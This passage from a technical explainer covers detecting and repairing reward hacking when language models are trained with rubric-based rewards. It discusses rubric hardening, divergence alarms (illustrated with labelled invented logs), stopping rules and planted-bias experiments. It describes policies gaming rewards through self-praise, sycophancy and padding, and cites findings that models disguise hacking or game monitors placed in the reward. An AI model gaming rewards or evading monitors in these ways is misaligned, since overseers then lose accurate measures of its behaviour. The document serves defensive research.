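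When Fan and Yoon trained a new model on the final criteria from the start, its HealthBench-Hard score rose only from 8.8 to 9.0, so the final criteria were not simply better than the earlier ones. They suggest that the updates work because they follow the policy's current errors, and criteria that suit a late stage of training may do little for a model that is just starting.

The main results compare final accuracy and don't measure how much false credit remained, so they are indirect evidence about hacking. Because the rewrites have to preserve what each criterion originally demanded, they can stop a verifier from giving credit for a vague remark but can't add a quality that the rubric left out. The reward does that separately, with a penalty for irrelevant, incoherent or padded answers. Every version of the method that the researchers compared included this penalty, so its own effect is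 unknown.

### Adding criteria for what answers should avoid

The most direct way to deal with missing criteria is to add them. Yang and colleagues describe a method called RIFL that adds a fixed set of negative criteria to every rubric to penalise known tricks. The extra requirement in Viswanathan and colleagues' checklists served a similar purpose. Answers had to address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic information, and this requirement carried the maximum weight. Neither paper gives a figure for how much hacking the added criteria prevented. Mahmoud and colleagues list added negative criteria and new weights among the experiments still to be done.

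Their results suggest that new weights alone wouldn't be enough. If presence and absence criteria had each held half the weight, the changes they observed would still have raised the reward by about 6 percentage points, because the share of absence criteria met fell by only 2 points. After training, answers met the criteria that forbid false statements slightly more often (39.1% against 36.2%), although the same judge models rated the answers lower for factual correctness. A policy trained on different weights would behave differently, so the 6-point figure isn't a forecast. But the existing absence criteria detected little of the damage, and giving them more weight can't correct for faults they don't detect.

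A developer can also look for gaps in the rubric before training starts. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one language model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion. If a separate judge confirms the fault, another model revises the rubric until that answer fails. In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and the original rubric checks only the name. The process runs for up to seven rounds.

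On nine sets of answer pairs, rubrics revised this way ranked the better answer higher 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly from the prompt and 74.0% for the best competing method. Without the instruction to attack the rubric, accuracy was 72.8%, so searching for exploits seems to account for much of the gain. The researchers also report the best results in 13 of 15 reinforcement-learning tests. These figures again measure ranking accuracy and final performance. The attacks come from a model predicting what a policy might do, and a policy that writes a million answers may find faults that seven rounds of attack missed.

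## Using diverging scores as a warning of reward hacking

Tests before training can't find every trick that a policy will discover, so a developer also has to watch for hacking during training. The combined score is little use for this, because it rises whether or not the answers improve. Separate attribute scores give the developer more to watch, but when two of them move apart, the cause is often something other than the policy gaming one of them. A more reliable warning needs a score that the policy isn't trained on.

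### Honest trade-offs and inflated scores

If the correctness score rises during training while the conciseness score falls, the policy might be padding its answers with confident detail that the correctness head wrongly rewards. Or it might be adding explanations that make its answers more accurate but longer. The two scores would move the same way in both cases.

A developer can tell these cases apart by comparing the score for a single quality with an outside reference score. For example, doctors could grade the correctness of a sample of answers. Their grades and the trained correctness score are meant to measure the same thing, so they should rise and fall together.

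Writing each score as the real quality q plus an error e shows the difference between these comparisons:

trained correctness − trained conciseness = (q_correct − q_concise) + (e_correct − e_concise)

trained correctness − outside correctness = e_correct − e_outside

The gap between a correctness score and a conciseness score can grow even if both are perfectly accurate, because the answers' real correctness and conciseness can change. When the trained correctness score is compared with an outside check of correctness, the real correctness cancels out and only the errors remain. If the outside check is as accurate as before, and the trained score rises further above it, the trained score overrates the answers more than it used to.

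Errors that the trained score and the outside check share also cancel, so a steady gap doesn't prove that the answers are sound. And the gap can grow because the outside check has got worse, for instance if doctors in a hurry miss correct points in longer answers. A growing gap is strong evidence of hacking, but someone still has to read the answers.

A short search found no study that tests divergence between attribute heads as an alarm, and so no measured false-alarm rate. The nearest evidence comes from methods that compare several estimates of overall quality. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared their method with Adv-RM, which looks for answers on which reward models disagree and retrains on them. With Llama-3.1-8B, the sycophancy rate was 47.6% after training with Adv-RM and 36.4% with their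 method. They attribute the difference to biases that all the reward models had learned from the same data and that therefore cause no disagreement.

### Two invented logs

In this invented log, the reward is 0.8 times the correctness score plus 0.2 times the conciseness score. The outside check uses the same scale as the correctness head.

| Training step | Correctness | Conciseness | Reward | Outside correctness check | Correctness gap |
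|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.04 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 200 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 3.26 | 3.2 | 0.1 |
| 400 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 3.42 | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| 600 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 3.48 | 2.8 | 1.0 |

Up to step 200, the answers improve. The outside check rises almost as much as the trained correctness score, and conciseness hardly changes. After that, the trained correctness score keeps rising while the outside check falls, and by step 600 the answers are less correct than at the start.

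The two trained scores also move apart, but that alone wouldn't have shown the problem. If the outside check's scores had been 3.0, 3.2, 3.5 and 3.7, the correctness and conciseness columns would be unchanged, and the correctness gap would never exceed 0.1. The policy would be giving up brevity for real accuracy. If the developer objected to that trade, the remedy would be to change the weights, not to repair the correctness head.

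In the next log, the policy has learned a trick that raises every trained score. For example, it might end each answer with a line that praises the answer as accurate, thorough and brief.

| Training step | Correctness | Completeness | Conciseness | Outside correctness check | Correctness gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 200 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 0.2 |
| 400 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
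| 600 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 1.3 |

The highest and lowest trained scores are 0.2 apart at every step, so comparing them gives no warning of reward hacking. A developer who saw only these three columns would think training was going better than in the first log, although this log's correctness gap is larger.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar result. The reward for solving school mathematics problems was the average judgement of four language models, including the one being trained. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the average judgement kept rising.

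### What to record and what to keep out of the reward

A developer needs to use the same held-out prompts at every checkpoint, so that changes in the scores don't come from easier or harder prompts. For each answer, the log should include the text, every attribute score, the combined score, the length and the results of the outside checks. The developer should also save the policy at each checkpoint, because they may need to go back to an earlier version after an alarm.

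Using more prompts lets the log show smaller changes. If the difference between the trained score and the outside check has a standard deviation of 1 point across answers, the average difference has a standard error of 0.06 with 300 prompts and 0.18 with 30. Thirty graded answers would be enough to detect the gap of 1.0 in the first log, but not the gap of 0.1.

Many developers already log the KL divergence, which is worth doing but can't replace an outside check. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* explains that a policy can adopt a rewarded habit, such as a flattering tone, while barely changing the overall KL.

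Outside checks are expensive, so the developer should start with the attributes where failure could do the most harm, which for medical answers means correctness. The developer also needs someone who hasn't seen the list of attributes to judge whole answers, because checking each listed attribute can't detect damage to a quality that isn't on the list.

None of these checks should contribute to the reward, because training would then reward the policy for fooling them. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) warn in *SimHack* that interventions during training encourage coding models to disguise their hacking. In some setups in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), the model's accuracy fell to less than half its starting level, which the paper counts as a way of hacking the monitor.

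A check that isn't part of the reward also becomes less reliable with repeated use. Picking the checkpoint that scores highest on the check is a mild form of best-of-n, and fixing the reward each time the check reveals a problem gradually fits the reward to the check. A developer who can afford it should hold back another check, such as a small set of answers that experts grade only at the end.

The outside check also must not share the training judge's biases. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compares two models trained in its test environment, CHERRL, one with an ordinary judge and the other with a judge altered to favour self-praise. On a test of instruction following, the first scored 33.3 and the second 23.7. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers to general requests, the second scored higher, 10.5 against 8.5.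 The researchers suspect that the Arena-Hard judge rewards some of the same habits.

### Checking each score against its own quality

*Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows that checking an attribute score against whether the whole answer is good produces false alarms precisely when the policy improves. The check may seem sufficient because many developers already have labels for whole-answer quality.

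Suppose a mathematics answer succeeds only if it is correct and in the right format, and a developer wants to know whether the format score still works. A standard measure is the AUC, the chance that the score ranks a random successful answer above a random failed one, counting ties as half. Let q be the share of failed answers that are already in the right format. A perfect format score ranks a success above every badly formatted failure but ties with the well-formatted ones, so

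AUC = (1 − q) × 1 + q × ½ = 1 − q/2

As the policy learns the format, fewer failures are badly formatted and q approaches 1. The AUC then approaches 0.5, which is no better than guessing, even though the format score is still perfect. On a set of school mathematics problems, Cieślak and Łubiński calculated that the AUC of a perfect format score would fall from 0.922 to 0.519.

They tested the consequences on a task in which language models proposed ways to process heart recordings. The component score had to predict whether a proposal met limits such as memory and processing time. One alarm was set to go off when the AUC for overall success fell by at least 0.05. It went off in all four settings, even though the component score still predicted perfectly whether proposals met the limits. A second alarm, which checked only the quality of those predictions, did not go off in any setting.

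The scores in this test came from small classifiers, not large language models, but the formula doesn't depend on model size. A developer should therefore compare a correctness score with correctness labels and a conciseness score with conciseness labels. The sample also has to include answers that fail on the quality being scored, even if the current policy rarely produces them.

### Setting a threshold from a trusted early stretch

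Scores vary from one checkpoint to the next, so the developer needs to know how much the gap between them changes when there is no reward hacking. The developer can measure this at the start of training, as long as people have read enough of the answers to rule out hacking.

Suppose the developer saves a checkpoint every 25 steps during the run in the first log, and people find no hacking in the eight checkpoints up to step 200. Across those eight, the correctness gap averages 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.08. A common rule is to set the alarm at three standard deviations above the average, which is 0.29 here. The gap reaches 0.5 by step 400, so the alarm goes off before then.

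A threshold of three standard deviations gives less protection against false alarms than it seems to. If the gaps followed a bell curve and the developer knew its true standard deviation, a false alarm would occur at about 0.13% of checkpoints. Eight checkpoints give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, which raises the rate to about 1.3%. That means 0.6 expected false alarms over the next 50 checkpoints, or about 3 if the developer watches five attributes. It is therefore better to treat a first crossing as a reason to collect a larger sample of new prompts, and to stop training if the gap on that sample is still above the threshold.

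The example assumes that both scores use the same scale. When they don't, the early stretch can also supply the conversion. *Better Call Reward* does this with a measure called the regret gap:

regret gap = (rise in proxy score) − α × (rise in reference score)

The number α is the slope of the line that best predicts the proxy score from the reference score over the first 10% of training. If the proxy rose by 2 points for each point the reference rose in that stretch, α is 2. If the proxy has since risen by 0.8 in total and the reference by 0.1, the regret gap is 0.8 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.6.

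Random error in the reference score weakens the apparent relationship between the two scores, which makes α too small. The regret gap then grows as the policy improves, even if the policy isn't hacking. Larger samples in the early stretch reduce this problem.

The trusted early stretch may itself contain hacking. The legal-reasoning model in *Better Call Reward* lost accuracy between steps 15 and 45, so in a 450-step run, trusting the first 10% would have meant treating the whole decline as normal. The experiments with CHERRL suggest that this is a general risk. The researchers compared how often each rewarded habit appeared in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. The two habits that were clearly less common in successful answers took hold only after step 450, while the other four took hold between steps 68 and 301. Training reinforces a habit early if it often appears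 in good answers, and such habits also look least like hacking.

Some alarms use the correlation between the proxy and reference scores over a recent stretch of training instead of the gap. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) includes an alarm that goes off when this correlation drops by more than 0.5 from its level early in training. The paper combines it with detectors for five other kinds of hacking and tests the set on games and control tasks. Experts judged 78.4% of the flagged episodes to be hacking, and the detectors found 81.7% of all hacking episodes. These figures don't show how well the correlation alarm works by itself or with language models. Unlike the gap, the correlation also falls towards zero when both scores level off and nothing has gone wrong, because only random variation remains.

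### Stopping when the outside score falls

A simpler rule ignores the trained score and stops training when the outside score drops several times in a row. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule in a simulation of a shared computing platform. In 60% of the simulated RLHF runs, the outside score peaked 55% to 75% of the way through, then fell. In the other 40%, it kept rising, with some noise, until the end.

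| Stopping rule | Share of stopped runs that were hacking | Hacking runs stopped | Healthy runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two consecutive drops in the outside score | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Training loss stops improving | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Halfway through every run | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |

The two-drop rule did extremely well in this simulation, but the simulation involved no real training and its healthy runs never levelled off. On a real plateau, the outside score varies around a constant value. If that variation is independent from one check to the next, any three consecutive checks have a 1 in 6 chance of being in descending order, and ten checks have a 77% chance of containing two drops in a row. A developer should therefore also require the total drop to be larger than the variation in the early stretch would explain.

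The result also depends on hacking being common. If only 5% of runs involved hacking, and the rule still stopped the same share of hacking runs and the same share of healthy runs, about 22% of the stopped runs would be healthy.

In the simulation, the rule saved 24% of the planned computing time with a check after every 5% of training. It saved less than 1% with a check after every 30%, because most of the run was over before two drops could occur.

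The two-drop rule can't detect hacking that makes the outside score level off instead of fall, as the reference score did in Wang and colleagues' rerun of the overoptimization experiment. An alarm on the gap between the scores would cover that case, so using both makes sense.

Results from an earlier run are a poor substitute for either alarm. Deng and colleagues found that hacking starts at substantially different points, even in repeated runs of the same training recipe. Their simulator uses a few smaller runs to predict the median starting step for a new recipe, with an error of 11.3%. That helps a developer decide when to check most often, but an individual run may start hacking well before the median. A larger model can also find strategies that smaller ones don't use. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) describes a traffic simulation in which a more capable model adopted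 a new strategy that sharply reduced the true reward, and the behaviour of smaller models had given little warning of it.

### Planting a bias to date the onset

To test a detector properly, researchers need to know when hacking really began. CHERRL makes this possible by adding a known bias to the reward:

proxy score = clean score + 0.5 × b

The clean score comes from a judge that reads the rubric. A second judge sets b to 1 if the answer has the planted feature and 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, a friendly closing, praise for the answer itself and a fixed three-part format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B using GRPO on two datasets, HealthBench and the instruction-following set VerInstruct, with one planted feature per run.

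The average gap between the proxy and clean scores is half the share of answers with the feature, so a gap of 0.10 means 20% of the answers earned the bonus. The researchers also measured how common the feature was among answers with a proxy score of at least 0.99. To tie the rise in reward to a visible pattern in the answers, they dated the onset to the first step at which both measures, averaged over five steps, passed their thresholds.

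Since any single threshold would be arbitrary, they tried 12 pairs of thresholds, with gaps of 0.08 to 0.12 and shares of 15% to 30%. They used the most common result as the reference onset and the earliest and latest results as its range. The range was narrow in most runs, but for the planted format it ran from step 301 to step 443 because the policy adopted the format gradually.

Reward hacking developed in six of the eight runs. The researchers then gave several detectors only the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, which a developer would ordinarily have. Their own detector, RHDA, is a language model that can sample answers from any step, count phrases and run small programs. Claude Code, a general coding assistant, had similar freedom. A fixed monitor read three answers, with the policy's reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps.

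| Planted feature and dataset | Reference onset | RHDA | Claude Code with Opus | Fixed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly closing, HealthBench | 68 | 75 | 90 | No alert |
| Particular words, HealthBench | 91 | 86 | 110 | No alert |
| Particular words, VerInstruct | 116 | 132 | 151 | 169 |
| Fixed format, VerInstruct | 301 | 383 | 121 | 283 |
| Self-praise, HealthBench | 460 | 454 | 450 | No alert |
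| Self-praise, VerInstruct | 478 | 482 | 470 | 332 |

RHDA's estimate of the onset was off from the reference by 20 steps on average, and most of that error came from the format run, where its estimate was within the range. The fixed monitor missed half of the cases, and a version that was also given the scores missed just as many. The more flexible detectors seem to do better because they compare answers across steps. For example, a friendly closing line looks suspicious only once it has spread to most answers.

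RHDA also costs only about 5 US cents per run. But every run in the test contained hacking, so the test could not measure a false-alarm rate. The two runs in which the policy never adopted the planted habit could have provided a first estimate. The detectors also searched complete logs after training, which is easier than raising an alarm during training. All the planted habits left clear traces in the wording or layout, unlike a subtle factual error.

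### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal called the self-internalization gap, which needs no outside judge. It compares the policy's answers with and without access to the rubric.

At each checkpoint, they put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sampled ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculated how likely the same policy was to write each of those answers with the rubric and without it:

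gap = average of [ log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with the rubric ]

The gap is normally negative, because these answers are more likely when the policy is given the rubric. If the average log-probability per token is −1.4 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.5. A gap closer to zero means that the policy now answers ordinary prompts much as it would with the rubric. The negative of the gap estimates the KL divergence per token between the policy's output distributions with and without the rubric.

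The signal works only if the answers written with the rubric stay good throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues checked this in the two runs with the weak verifier. In medicine, those answers had reference scores of 0.75 to 0.83 throughout, while the policy's ordinary answers never scored above 0.38. So when the gap moved away from zero again, the policy was moving away from good answers.

Within each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the reference score at 0.91 to 0.97. Both rose early in training, which would produce a high correlation even if neither could predict the other's later decline. The timing of the peak is better evidence. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the reference score's peak. With the weak verifier, the training reward was highest at or near the end, so it gave no signal to stop earlier.

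The researchers repeated the weak-verifier medical run with larger policies.

| Policy size | Step at which the gap peaked | Step at which the reference score peaked |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 250 | 250 |
| 14 billion parameters | 200 | 200 |
| 32 billion parameters | 325 | 400 |

Stopping at the gap's peak would have given a reference score at most 0.13% below the best checkpoint's. Stopping at the highest training reward would have given a score 0.45% to 1.81% below it. The gap was a good guide to choosing a checkpoint, but in these runs a poor choice didn't lower the reference score much. A developer also has to train past a peak to recognise it.

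The runs with the strong verifier showed a more important limit. The gap kept moving towards zero until the end, so a developer relying on it would have continued training. Yet judges who didn't see the rubric usually preferred the starting model to the trained medical policy. The gap measures how far the policy has absorbed the rubric, so it can't reveal faults that the rubric leaves out. It can usefully supplement outside judges when they are too expensive to run at every checkpoint, but it can't replace them.

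### What to do after an alarm

Training should stop while someone investigates, since every further step may reinforce the hacking. Stopping may be worthwhile even if the problem isn't fixed. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model gave better answers when training stopped at a warning from a hacking detector called MOP than when it was trained fully, with or without a KL penalty. The paper relied on GPT-4 both to judge the answers and to identify hacking, so this evidence isn't fully independent.

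The developer should then read answers with high rewards and answers where the two scores differ most, and have people judge whether the trained score or the outside check is wrong. If the outside check is wrong, training can continue with a better one.

Reading only the latest answers can show how a model is hacking its reward but not when it started. An early version of a CHERRL detector compared little more than the first and last checkpoints and dated the onset to step 631, more than 500 steps too late. The researchers recommend finding a suspicious habit, counting how often it occurs at widely spaced checkpoints, and then closely examining the interval where it becomes more common. A convincing case includes earlier answers without the habit, a period when it spreads, and later answers where it still earns reward.

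This also guards against fixing the wrong problem. In the HealthBench run with planted self-praise, one version of RHDA identified the onset to within one step but described the problem as a formatting template. A developer who acted on that description would have penalised formatting and left the reward for self-praise in place.

The repair depends on the cause. A head that rewards tone needs new examples or an edit, a vague criterion needs rewording, and a missing quality needs its own score. If the answers show a real trade-off, the developer should change the weights or limit one of the scores.

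Retraining a score on the policy's latest answers can damage the score. Cieślak and Łubiński responded to the false alarms in their heart-recording task by retraining the component score on recent proposals, with overall success as the label. Averaged over the four settings, the chance that the score ranked an acceptable proposal above an unacceptable one fell from 100% to 71.9%. When the retrained score was used to help select proposals, more of the selected proposals broke the limits. Using correct labels for the component itself prevented most of the damage, but the chance of a correct ranking still fell to 76.5% in one setting because the policy's recent proposals contained too few failures to learn from. Mixing in proposals from the starting policy kept that chance at 100% in every setting.

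The developer should retrain the correctness head on old mistakes as well as new ones. Before using the repaired head, they should test it on answers from the starting policy, the answers that triggered the warning, and new answers that use similar tricks.

Beigi and colleagues compared two ways to use known exploits. They trained a language model to find answers that a reward model overrated, and a classifier called the Auditor to recognise those answers from the reward model's internal features. With Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary PPO produced sycophancy in 67.6% of cases. Retraining the reward model on the exploits reduced this to 43.1%. Multiplying the reward by a factor based on the Auditor's confidence that an answer was genuine reduced it to 36.4%, close to the 34.1% before PPO. But an Auditor that changes the reward is part of what the policy optimises against, so the developer would still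 need a separate check that doesn't affect the reward.

After the repair, training should resume from a checkpoint before the trick began to spread, because later versions of the policy have already learned it. In the first invented log, that checkpoint is step 200, where the outside check was highest and people had found no hacking. Before resuming, the developer can rescore the saved answers from every checkpoint with the repaired correctness score. If that score still rises between steps 200 and 600, the repair hasn't worked, and resuming would probably teach the policy the same trick again. If it now falls along with the outside check, training can continue from step 200, with a new trusted stretch and new thresholds for the repaired score.
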